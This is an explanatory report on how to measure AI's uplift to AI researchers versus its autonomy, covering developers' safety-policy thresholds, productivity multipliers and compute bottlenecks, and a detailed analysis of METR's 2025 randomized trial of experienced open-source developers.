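# Measuring how much AI speeds up researchers and whether it can do AI research alone

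## The two questions and why they need different evidence

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making AI models more capable, more reliable or cheaper to run. At companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, AI models now do part of this work, mostly as agents, which are models that can take a series of actions, such as running code and reading the results, to complete a task. A researcher can ask an agent to write an experiment, run it, and fix it if it crashes overnight.

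People who build or assess AI systems want to know how much more researchers achieve with AI than they would without it, which is called uplift. They also want to know whether an AI system can do research from start to finish without human help, which is called autonomy. A system can have plenty of one and little of the other, and evidence about one can be nearly useless for judging the other. The two are easy to confuse because a better model will often raise both.

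### What AI research consists of

Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Its entries are too broad to help with AI research. One task is to analyze problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost everything an AI engineer does. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists over sixty narrower tasks that people do at the leading AI companies and sorts them into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Epoch AI drew the list from earlier literature and brainstorming, and calls it a first attempt.

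A hypothetical project shows what the phases involve. A researcher suspects that a new filter for training data would make her company's models better at mathematics. Someone has to decide whether the idea is worth two weeks of her time and a share of the computing budget. She then designs a comparison, such as one between two small models trained identically except for the filter. She builds the filter, the training code and the datasets. She runs the training, watching for failures and restarting stalled runs. She analyzes the scores to check whether the difference is bigger than chance would explain and whether any test problems got into the training data. Finally, she communicates the result to the colleagues who choose what goes into the next large model.

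Agents now do a good deal of the building and running, but much less of the deciding. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI sorted the output of its coding agents by Epoch AI's phases. In January 2026 the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with marked increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. OpenAI measured output in tokens, the small chunks of text that models produce. Tokens are a poor measure of importance, because a decision to drop a project fits in one sentence while a training script may need a thousand lines. Still, OpenAI also says that people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

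Even in the phases where agents are busiest, they often fail or need help. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports OpenAI's later figures for the share of research tasks that agents finished without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25% of jobs that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users.

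OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the preceding six months. Those sessions may well have saved the researchers time, but they don't show the system working autonomously.

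Epoch AI's rating scale also mixes the two questions. Its staff scored sixty tasks from 0 to 5: AI adds nothing (0), is occasionally convenient (1), gives real speedups while the human mostly leads (2), does large chunks under close direction (3), does most of the task from a high-level request (4), or does the task end to end with little or no human involvement (5). This is a sensible way to survey so many tasks quickly, and Epoch AI admits that the scores are subjective. But the lower scores mostly describe how much a person gains, while the higher ones mostly describe how little the person is needed. A system need not speed up researchers before it can work alone, although a single scale suggests that progression.

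### High on one, low on the other

Suppose the filtering project takes the researcher ten working days without AI: half a day to decide, a day and a half to design, four days to build, one to run, two to analyze and one to write up.

Now suppose she has an assistant that writes good code on request but fails at any project it handles alone. On this project, it trains the two models on different amounts of data, doesn't detect the error, and reports a meaningless difference. It makes a mistake like this every time, so its autonomy on the project is zero. When she directs it, though, building takes one day instead of four, analysis takes one day, and the write-up takes half a day. The project now takes five and a half days, so she can finish about 1.8 times as many in a year.

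A researcher at another company has an agent that, given only the question, returns a sound experiment and a correct report every time, so it is fully autonomous on this project. But her company requires a person to reproduce any result before it goes into a large training run, and that takes her eight days. Briefing the agent takes another half day, so she spends eight and a half days on a project that used to take her ten. She completes only about 1.2 times as many projects as before, even though her system is far more capable than the first researcher's.

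Then suppose the second company comes to trust the agent and asks only for a day of spot checks. The researcher's share of the work falls to a day and a half, and she could finish nearly seven times as many projects if the company has enough computers to run them all. The uplift changed because the company changed a rule, even though the model stayed the same.

### Why uplift needs a counterfactual

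Uplift therefore depends on the people and their organization as well as the tool. It varies with how well the researchers use the system, how much checking their employer requires, how long experiments wait for a free computer, and what the staff do with the hours they save. Some of the gain may go to people who never used the tool. At OpenAI, several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers troubleshoot their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as researchers turned to agents, and one team stopped its sessions and put the time into improving its systems. Measuring only the researchers who used the agents would miss the time that team saved. A capable tool also does not guarantee a gain. In a trial in early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI than without it.

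Measuring uplift also requires estimating the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the AI, because it can't be observed for the same piece of work. The researcher cannot do the filtering project once with AI and once without, because the second time she would already know whether the filter works. So every uplift figure relies on a substitute, which may be other people, other tasks, an earlier year, or the researcher's own guess about how long the job would have taken.

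An accurate measurement can still mislead if it is compared with a poor baseline. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The number had risen along with the use of Codex, the company's coding agent. But OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew significantly over that period, so the earlier counts don't show how many experiments the same people would have run with the new computers and no agents.

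Autonomy is a property of a model together with its tools, here meaning the software that lets it run code, its instructions and its computing budget. A tester can measure it directly by giving the agent a task, letting it work without human help and checking the result. The tester does not have to estimate what would have happened without the agent, and can repeat the trial many times or rerun it as soon as a new model is released. Another laboratory with the same model and tools should get roughly the same result, whereas one could not expect this of an uplift estimate.

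Such a test is evidence only about the tasks it includes, and tasks that are easy to set up and score are not a fair sample of research. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small language model with coordinating five projects at once, in a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success. A failure may also reflect poor tools or a small budget rather than the limits of the model. And an agent that completes every task in the test may still need a person for the one step in a real project that the test didn't measure.

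A test of autonomy also doesn't show how much uplift AI provides, except at the extreme. If agents could reliably carry out all six phases, research would speed up a great deal wherever human labor had been the bottleneck. Below that level, a low autonomy score doesn't rule out large uplift. The first researcher's assistant nearly doubled her output, but it would score zero on any test that required the whole project.

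This is why people often claim that uplift is harder and slower to measure credibly than autonomy. The logical case is strong, since measuring uplift requires a counterfactual and measuring autonomy does not. The claim is less obviously true in practice. A company can survey its researchers about uplift in an afternoon, while experts may need weeks to judge whether an agent's open-ended research is any good. Whether the claim holds depends mostly on what counts as a credible measurement.

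### Who needs the answers

AI developers are the first to need answers to both questions, because they have written the questions into their safety policies. In such a policy, a company names capabilities that would make a model dangerous and commits to safeguards once a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) warns that a major acceleration in AI research could bring new capabilities and risks faster than the company's oversight could identify and deal with them. It describes its thresholds in general as things an AI system might "help someone do or might be able to do on its own", which is close to the distinction between uplift and autonomy.

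OpenAI's lower threshold for AI research is about uplift. A model reaches it when its impact equals "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. OpenAI must then apply stricter security controls. The comparison with 2024 is hard to make because the company's staff, computers and methods have all changed since then. Testing the model alone could not show that it had reached the threshold.

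The upper threshold can be met in two ways. One is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", which calls for tests of autonomy. The other is an improvement of a full model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. This concerns the pace of progress, the rate at which AI capabilities improve over time, so it calls for evidence about trends. OpenAI labels the agent a leading indicator and the faster progress a lagging one. If either occurs, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. This wording may change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new framework was on the way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 version on September 1.

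Anthropic's current threshold also concerns the pace of progress. According to Anthropic (2026), version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February, described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The company clarified in April that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. The later changes it lists, up to version 3.3 in May, concern other matters. Showing that AI has met this threshold therefore requires evidence of a trend in capabilities and some reason to think that AI caused it.

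The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had one threshold for automation and one for acceleration. A model would reach the automation threshold if it could fully do the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost, so evaluators need to test its autonomy. It would reach the acceleration threshold if its use had already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, so evaluators again need data on trends and an explanation of what caused them.

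It can still be hard to judge whether a model has reached a threshold for autonomy. In March 2025 Anthropic created a separate threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". People outside the AI companies also have a stake in these judgments, and OpenAI has argued that AI companies should be required to track publicly how far AI is improving AI.

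### Five sources of evidence

Almost everything that developers and outside assessors have to go on comes from five sources:

- Randomized trials assign people or tasks by lot to work with or without AI, so that the group without it stands in for the counterfactual.
- Surveys ask researchers how much AI helps them, and so leave each person to imagine the counterfactual.
- Telemetry consists of records that work produces automatically, such as code merged, experiments run and agent sessions, and it shows what changed more readily than why.
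- Trends in capability bear on the pace of progress: in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, for example, the best score on a broad index of model ability grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two before.
- Agent tests give a system research tasks and score the results, as when Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work in November 2026 and found that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

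## Choosing what to measure: speed, value or the pace of progress

The claim that AI makes researchers three times as productive can mean at least three things. The researchers may finish a given set of tasks in a third of the time. Their work in a month may be worth three times as much. Their company's models may be improving three times as fast as they otherwise would. These figures can differ widely for the same people in the same month.

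The speed multiplier compares the hours needed for a fixed set of tasks:

speed multiplier = hours the tasks take without AI ÷ hours the same tasks take with AI

The value multiplier compares what a person produces in the same working time, and lets the tasks change:

value multiplier = value of a period's work with AI ÷ value of a period's work without AI

The change in the pace of progress compares growth rates:

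change in pace = yearly growth in AI capabilities with AI's contribution ÷ yearly growth without it

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) used effective compute as its unit for growth in capabilities. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If the pace triples, effective compute grows as much in one year as it would otherwise have grown in three. METR worked on this definition with forecasting experts, but still saw signs that some participants had understood it differently.

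### How the choice of tasks changes the answer

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. Her core tasks are the experiments her project depends on, and each takes 10 hours without AI and 8 with it. She can also build interactive dashboards for exploring her data. Each dashboard takes 10 hours without AI and 1 with it. A dashboard is worth 0.15 of a core task, and only eight are worth making.

Without AI, she builds no dashboards, because each would take 10 hours, enough time to complete a core task. She completes 4 core tasks a week. With AI, an hour of dashboard work produces 0.15 of a core task's value, more than the 0.125 from an hour of core work, so she builds all eight dashboards in 8 hours. She spends the other 32 hours completing 4 core tasks.

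| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the old tasks (4 core tasks) | 40 hours ÷ 32 hours | 1.25x |
| Speed on the new tasks (4 core tasks, 8 dashboards) | 120 hours ÷ 40 hours | 3x |
| Value | 5.2 ÷ 4 | 1.3x |

If someone asks her how long this week's work would have taken without AI, she would be right to say "three times as long". But without AI, she could have skipped the dashboards and still finished 5 core tasks. The dashboards account for most of the 3x, although they only raised the value of her week from 5 to 5.2.

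In a research note from May, METR (2026) argues that speed on old tasks is generally the lowest of the three measures and speed on new tasks the highest, with value in between. The argument infers how much people value their work from the alternatives they turned down. With AI, the researcher could have done her old week's tasks 1.25 times over. She preferred a different week, so that week must be worth at least 1.25 times the old one. Without AI, she could have done a third of the new week's tasks in her 40 hours. She preferred her old week of 4 core tasks, so a third of the new week is worth no more than the old week, and the whole new week is worth at most three times as much. Economists have long used the same reasoning to put bounds on changes in the cost of living.

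For the proof, *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), the mathematical companion to METR's note, assumes that people choose their tasks to get the most value and that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. The proof also requires people to know how much AI helps with each task. Someone who overrates AI may move to tasks where it barely helps, and her speed on those tasks could then be lower than on her old ones. METR adds that people sometimes use a tool in order to learn it, so any benefit comes later, and that there is no standard way to divide a working day into tasks.

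The bounds are closer together when AI speeds up all tasks by similar amounts. In METR's example, an engineer splits her day evenly between writing documents and writing code changes. If AI doubles her speed at code changes alone, the bounds are 1.33x and 1.5x. If it makes her five times as fast at code changes, the bounds are 1.67x and 3x, and the value multiplier is 2.24x under METR's assumption about how she values the two kinds of work.

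Speed on new tasks can overstate value without limit. If each dashboard would have taken 100 hours without AI instead of 10, the researcher's two weeks and the value multiplier would be unchanged, but her speed on the new tasks would rise to 21x. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick, at least where its value is far below the time it appears to save. Either Cunningham or Whitfill (it is unclear from the note which) began building personal apps once a coding agent could make one in minutes rather than the months he would have needed. He had built almost none before, which suggests he hadn't valued them much.

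Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in April 2026 its model Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes may have been very useful, but no one had thought them worth four years of an engineer's time, so the estimate doesn't measure their value.

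Estimates based on AI sessions usually measure speed on new tasks, and the selection of tasks is favorable because people use AI where they expect it to help. In February, METR (2026) used records from seven of its technical staff to estimate time savings of about 1.5x to 13x on tasks they did with a coding agent, and described this as a soft upper bound on their true uplift. Researchers can use surveys to ask about value directly, but the answers are only opinions. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median estimate was 3x for speed but between 1.4x and 2x for value.

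Estimates that start from a list of old tasks can also be too high. Tamkin and McCrory estimated in 2025 that the Claude chatbot raised productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found people using it for 11% of the work in O\*NET, weighted by wages, and estimated that it cut the time for that work by 80%. METR thinks the result is probably too high. The 80% comes from the requests people sent to Claude, such as translating one paragraph, and it probably doesn't hold for everything a translator does under the same O\*NET heading.

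### From faster tasks to faster research

Even a correct speed multiplier for some tasks says little about a whole job until one knows how much of the job those tasks make up. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made the point in 1967 about machines with many processors. Let a job take one unit of time, and let AI make a share *p* of it run *s* times as fast. That share now takes *p* ÷ *s*, and the rest still takes 1 − *p*. Dividing the old time by the new gives Amdahl's law:

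speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p* ÷ *s*)

If 70% of the work runs 10 times as fast, the whole job takes 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37 of the original time, a speedup of 2.7x. The other 30% of the work now takes up about four-fifths of the total time. A better agent for the same tasks would therefore add little, since even doing them instantly would raise the overall speedup to only 3.3x. Extending the tenfold speedup to 90% of the work would raise it to 5.3x.

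Amdahl's law holds the mix of tasks fixed, so it gives the speed multiplier on old tasks, and the value multiplier may be higher. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, gives an example based on Anthropic's engineers, who merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa assumes that the extra code is as good as the old, that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that AI helps with nothing else. In his simplest model, they still spend half their time coding but do it eight times as fast, and the value of their work rises by the square root of 8, or 2.8x. Amdahl's law gives a speed multiplier of 1.8x on their old mix of tasks, and the speed multiplier on their new mix is 4.5x.

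Researchers also need computers on which to run experiments. A common way to combine the two inputs is a Cobb-Douglas function, in which each input has an exponent and the exponents add up to one:

research output = labor^*a* × computing power^(1 − *a*)

Here labor and computing power are multiples of what the company had before. If the exponent for labor is 0.4, an illustrative value, and computing power stays the same, 2.7 times the labor produces 2.7^0.4, or about 1.5 times the research output. If AI progress moves in step with research output, doubling its pace requires 2^(1 ÷ 0.4), or about 5.7 times the labor. By Amdahl's law, AI would have to do about 91% of the work ten times as fast to supply that much labor. If AI could help with only 70% of the work, it could not supply that much at any speed.

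The result depends heavily on the exponent, which Kwa sets at 0.55, a rough figure from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. With that exponent, his 2.8x for researchers becomes about 1.8x for research and development as a whole, and doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times the labor. He thinks this probably explains why Anthropic could report in April that it was "well short" of a doubled pace even though its researchers may have been more than twice as productive. He can't check this because Anthropic hasn't published its method, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his modeling.

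Kwa doesn't find 1.8x reassuring, because computing power is growing too. He estimates that it triples each year, which would raise research input by about 1.6x annually even if AI gave researchers no help. Any record of how fast models improve will therefore reflect this growth as well as any uplift from AI. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* separates the two effects by assuming that computing power continues to grow at a constant rate after AI has automated research, and then calculating how much faster software improves.

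### Whether labor can replace computing power

Economists haven't settled how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computers, but a Cobb-Douglas function assumes a particular answer. Better researchers might choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones, but they would still eventually have to test their ideas at scale.

The usual measure of how easily labor and computing power can replace each other is the elasticity of substitution. It is zero if the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, one for a Cobb-Douglas function, and higher if either input can readily replace the other. In the table, computing power is fixed and labor has an initial weight of 0.4.

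| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with 2.7x labor | Research output with 100x labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0x | 1.0x |
| 0.5 | 1.3x | 1.7x |
| 1 | 1.5x | 6.3x |
| 2.58 | 1.6x | 26x |

Any elasticity from 0.5 upward gives a fairly similar answer for a gain of 2.7x, but the answer depends almost entirely on the elasticity if a company expects AI to do the work of a hundred times its present staff.

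*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the main attempt to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers. Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers. If companies respond to such a change by shifting heavily toward computing power, the two inputs are good substitutes. On this reasoning, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58.

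They then tried a specification that counts experiments near the scale of the largest AI models instead of raw computing power. Those AI models had grown so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. So the same companies' records imply that labor can replace computing power very well or not at all, depending on whether one assumes that experiments must be run near the scale of the largest models.

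The data can't support strong conclusions. They consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training computing for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. An incorrect ratio would do no harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but they warn that a changing ratio could badly distort the second estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of its research and development computing going to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

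Whitfill and Wu, writing with Cunningham and others, call their own earlier findings inconclusive. The group suggests that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power and compare their progress. This would be expensive, though AI could replace some of the human labor. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. As recently as October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) omitted the experimental bottleneck from its model and left it to future research.

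AI labor also uses computing power. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. At some point, running more agents means running fewer experiments, and a model that treats the computing power available for experiments as fixed will then overstate the gain from AI labor.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of this by asking how much research productivity rises with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad score of model ability. They calculate that AI progress would speed itself up, without more staff or computers, if each point raised productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's researchers estimated in a survey that Claude multiplied their output by four. Claude models had gained 16 points since February 2025, so that works out to about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the 4x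 is very likely too high, and it describes people's output, which usually rises more than research as a whole. But the return per point was probably increasing over that period, so an average of 9% doesn't rule out reaching 15% soon.

### What Anthropic's threshold requires

These distinctions affect when a safety policy takes effect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a clarification issued in April, set out a more exact test. The test requires that the company observe or expect "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities, compared with what it would expect without significant contributions from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computers, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

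In a footnote's example, computing power grows threefold in a normal year and training methods become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow ninefold twice in a year, or 81-fold. Doubling the pace differs from doubling researchers' productivity, according to the footnote, "since doubling inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress."

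The gap between the two is larger than the earlier calculation suggests. If computing power still grows only threefold, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which means three years of normal improvement in one year. With a labor exponent of 0.4, tripling the pace at which methods improve takes about 16 times the labor, compared with 5.7 times for doubling it. With Kwa's exponent, tripling takes about 7 times the labor. These figures are illustrative, but they show why researchers could be several times as productive without Anthropic reaching its threshold.

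A survey or trial of researchers therefore can't show on its own whether the threshold has been reached. Besides the trend in capabilities, Anthropic needs to estimate how fast capabilities would have improved without AI, and to separate AI's contribution from that of new staff and computers. Under the policy, the threshold can also be reached through autonomy, if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

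Anthropic revised the definition again in July. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest rate the company observed over at least three model generations before AI contributed significantly. Suppose effective compute had always grown ninefold a year and still did, but would have slowed to threefold without AI. AI would have doubled the pace compared with what it would otherwise have been, which could have met the April definition. It would not meet the July definition, because the observed pace had not changed. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect the start of a dramatic acceleration, whereas AI's growing help may keep offsetting a slowdown from other causes, so that the pace stays steady.

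## Running a randomized trial: METR's study of early 2025

A randomized trial can show that AI caused a difference, because chance alone decides which work is done with AI. If that work differs from the rest by more than luck can plausibly explain, AI is the likely cause.

METR ran the best-known trial of this kind on programmers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues reported that 16 experienced developers took 19% longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI, though the developers thought it had made them faster.

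### Setting up the trial

METR recruited developers of open-source software, which anyone can read and propose changes to. It looked for them through professional networks, online forums and the profiles of contributors to popular projects. Fifty-one developers filled in an interest form, and 16 took part in the trial. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The repositories, where the projects' code is kept, averaged 1.1 million lines. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. It decided against a bonus for each finished task because developers might have split up their work or lowered their standards to earn more.

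Each developer then listed real tasks from their own repository, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and broke up most tasks that would take more than two hours. Listing the tasks in advance matters because AI can inflate other measures of output. Earlier trials inside companies had counted lines of code, which can rise when AI writes wordier code, or submitted changes, which can rise when a developer divides the same work into smaller pieces.

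Before learning which tasks would allow AI, developers forecast how long each task would take with and without it. These forecasts recorded how they expected AI to affect their speed and gave METR a measure of how hard each task was.

A simulated coin flip then determined whether developers could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, so the trial measured the effect of having AI available. They mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Only 44% had used Cursor before, though 93% had used tools such as ChatGPT. METR gave everyone a short training session.

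The developers did the tasks in any order they liked and submitted their code for the project's usual review. They reported how long they worked before and after the review, and they usually recorded their screens. METR labeled 143 hours of these recordings in steps of about ten seconds to see how the developers spent their time.

### Why METR randomized tasks instead of people

METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Each person therefore worked both with and without it, which largely canceled out differences between people. Those differences matter because two programmers can take very different amounts of time to do the same job. If METR had instead given AI to only eight of the 16 developers, a few unusually fast people in one group could have hidden any effect. Giving everyone more tasks would have helped only a little, because there would still have been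 only 16 people.

Suppose developers differ by about 30% in how long comparable tasks take them, and each developer's times vary by about 60% from task to task. With 16 people and 246 tasks, randomizing the tasks gives a standard error of about 8%. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to chance. Randomizing the people instead gives about 17%, and reducing that to 8% would take nearly 80 people, each doing as many tasks as before. The advantage of randomizing tasks was probably smaller in METR's trial, because the forecasts already accounted for most of the differences between developers.

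Even so, trials that randomize people usually have to be far larger than METR's. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed firm, which gave some of 4,867 developers an assistant that suggests code. Developers with the assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. METR's standard error was about 9 points with 16 people. The comparison is loose because many things affect how many tasks a person completes without affecting how long a given task takes.

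Randomizing tasks cannot capture gains that appear only when someone reorganizes a whole week around AI. It also lets developers hold back the tasks they would hate to do without AI. METR (2026) has since considered randomizing people to avoid that problem, but expects lower statistical power and more trouble with developers refusing to take part.

### Turning the times into an estimate

METR estimated the effect of AI with a regression, which compares tasks with and without AI while allowing for how hard they are:

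log(time) = *α* + *β* × AI + *δ* × log(forecast time without AI) + error

The variable *AI* is 1 for tasks where developers could use AI and 0 for the others. The regression uses logarithms because AI is more likely to change times by a percentage than by a fixed number of minutes. For example, a 19% slowdown adds about 2 minutes to a ten-minute task and about 23 minutes to a two-hour one. The coefficient *β* is the difference in log time between tasks with AI allowed and equally hard tasks without it, and *e*^*β* − 1 converts that difference to a percentage. METR's result corresponds to a *β* of about 0.17, or 19% more time.

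Adjusting for developers' forecasts changed the estimate considerably. The coin flips happened to assign slightly harder tasks to AI. Developers had expected those tasks to take 116 minutes on average without it, compared with 106 minutes for the others. Dividing the average time taken with AI by the average without it gives a slowdown of 34%, but much of that reflects the harder tasks. The adjustment introduces no bias, because developers made their forecasts before the coin flips.

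The forecasts also reduced the noise. Their correlation with the actual times was about 0.6, so they explain roughly a third of the variation in times between tasks. If the correlation is similar in log time, a trial without forecasts would have needed about 50% more tasks for the same precision.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time. As a speed multiplier, the estimate is 0.84x, with a range from 0.72x to 0.98x.

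### The gap between belief and measurement

Before starting, the developers forecast on average that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts who knew the design but not the result were further off. On average, 34 economists predicted a 39% cut, and 54 machine learning experts predicted 38%.

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones and had some idea of where AI would help, but they misjudged its overall effect on their speed. On tasks where they expected AI to save at least a third of the time, METR found no slowdown. The less time they expected to save, the more AI slowed them down. A manager could reasonably use opinions like these to choose which tasks to give to AI, but not to calculate how much time it saves.

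Developers made a forecast for every task, but after the trial they answered only one question about all their tasks together, so there is less evidence of what they believed afterward. Still, doing the work had barely changed their minds. One participant later wrote that coaxing an agent through repetitive work felt like a game and was more fun than writing similar code over and over. The notes he kept on each task showed how much time he had lost to the agent's mistakes.

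### Why AI slowed the developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence that five contributed to it, evidence against six, and unclear evidence on the other nine. They warn that the trial was too small for reliable comparisons between subgroups, so even the five are tentative.

Over-optimism is the best-supported explanation. Developers were free to ignore the AI, so it should have done little harm once they noticed it was wasting their time. Both their forecasts and their later estimates suggest they didn't notice.

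There is also fairly direct evidence that the AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the code changes Cursor generated, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to AI code. In the labeled recordings of tasks that allowed AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. One developer spent at least an hour trying to use AI to solve a problem, then discarded the code and solved the problem himself.

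The developers' expertise left less for AI to add. The slowdown was larger on tasks where they rated their experience highly, although METR collected these ratings for only the later half of the tasks. The two remaining explanations rest mostly on developers' reports that AI did worse in large, complicated repositories and that it lacked knowledge nobody had written down, such as which odd-looking line protects compatibility with an older version. METR had no comparison group of small, new projects to test either explanation.

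The nine unclear explanations have evidence on both sides, or very little on either:

| Possible explanation | Reason to suspect it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The trial encouraged overuse of AI | Several developers said it did | No clear difference between those who reported normal use and the rest |
| The tasks were unusual | They were shorter than normal work | Developers called them standard, and short tasks might favor AI |
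| AI led developers to do more on each task | They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour, though this could be chance | Those who reported doing more slowed down less |
| Developers did the AI tasks when tired | They chose the order | None reported doing this |
| Developers traded speed for ease | 69% kept using Cursor afterward | Some found AI no less effort |
| AI code needed more repair after review | Repairs averaged 15 minutes with AI and 9 without | The difference could be chance, and the code looked similar in quality |
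| Developers lacked skill with AI | The one developer with over 50 hours on Cursor was faster with AI | Others showed no improvement over their first 50 hours |
| Waiting for AI took time | It took about 4% of the time | This is too little to account for the whole slowdown |
| Better elicitation would have helped | Cursor generated little text per request | Earlier trials found speedups with equally little |

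METR thinks six explanations for the slowdown are unlikely, and most of them would make it an artifact of the experiment. An unfamiliar editor doesn't explain it, because developers who used similar editors with and without AI still slowed down by 24%. Unfinished tasks don't explain it either, because the slowdown was 21% among developers who completed everything they had committed to. On the tasks where METR could check reported times against recording lengths, the two measures gave slowdowns of 24% and 25%. Other statistical methods gave similar results, and developers mostly used leading models of the time.

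Cheating doesn't explain the result either. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a standard proposed in 2026, lists secret use of AI in the control group among the main threats to such trials. After excluding one developer for cheating widely, METR found secret use in 3 of 54 labeled recordings of tasks that forbade AI, which would barely change the estimate.

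### How many tasks a trial needs

The interval from 2% to 39% is wide, but it is enough to work out how large a more precise trial would have to be. In log time, the interval runs from log(1.02) = 0.020 to log(1.39) = 0.329, a width of 0.309. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error is 0.309 ÷ 3.92, or about 0.079.

Power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error. A 10% increase in time is 0.095 in logs, so detecting it requires a standard error of 0.095 ÷ 2.8, or 0.034. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, which gives:

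tasks needed = 246 × (0.079 ÷ 0.034)² ≈ 1,300

The same calculation for other effects shows how quickly the requirement changes:

| True change in time | Tasks needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 5% longer | about 5,000 |
| 10% longer | about 1,300 |
| 19% longer | about 400 |
| 20% shorter | about 240 |
| 50% shorter | about 25 |

METR's tasks averaged two hours, so at $150 an hour, the 246 tasks cost about $74,000 in pay, and 1,300 would cost about $390,000. A trial that only has to detect a halving of task time would cost far less. If AI now saves researchers that much time, cost is a weaker objection to running a basic trial than it was in 2025, although a precise estimate would still be expensive.

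If the true slowdown was 19%, METR's trial had only about a 60% chance of detecting it. Small trials that do detect an effect tend to overstate it, because smaller estimates would not have reached significance. The result also doesn't meet the stricter significance level of 0.005 that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new causal claims. METR's interval implies a p-value of about 0.03, so a trial of a tool with no effect would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time. At the 0.005 level, detecting a 10% change would take about 2,250 tasks.

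More tasks from the same developers would narrow the interval without making those developers more typical. The regression treats every task as independent, so the interval doesn't fully reflect how the result might differ with 16 other developers. Five of the study's 16 developers completed 112 of the 246 tasks.

### What the trial did not measure

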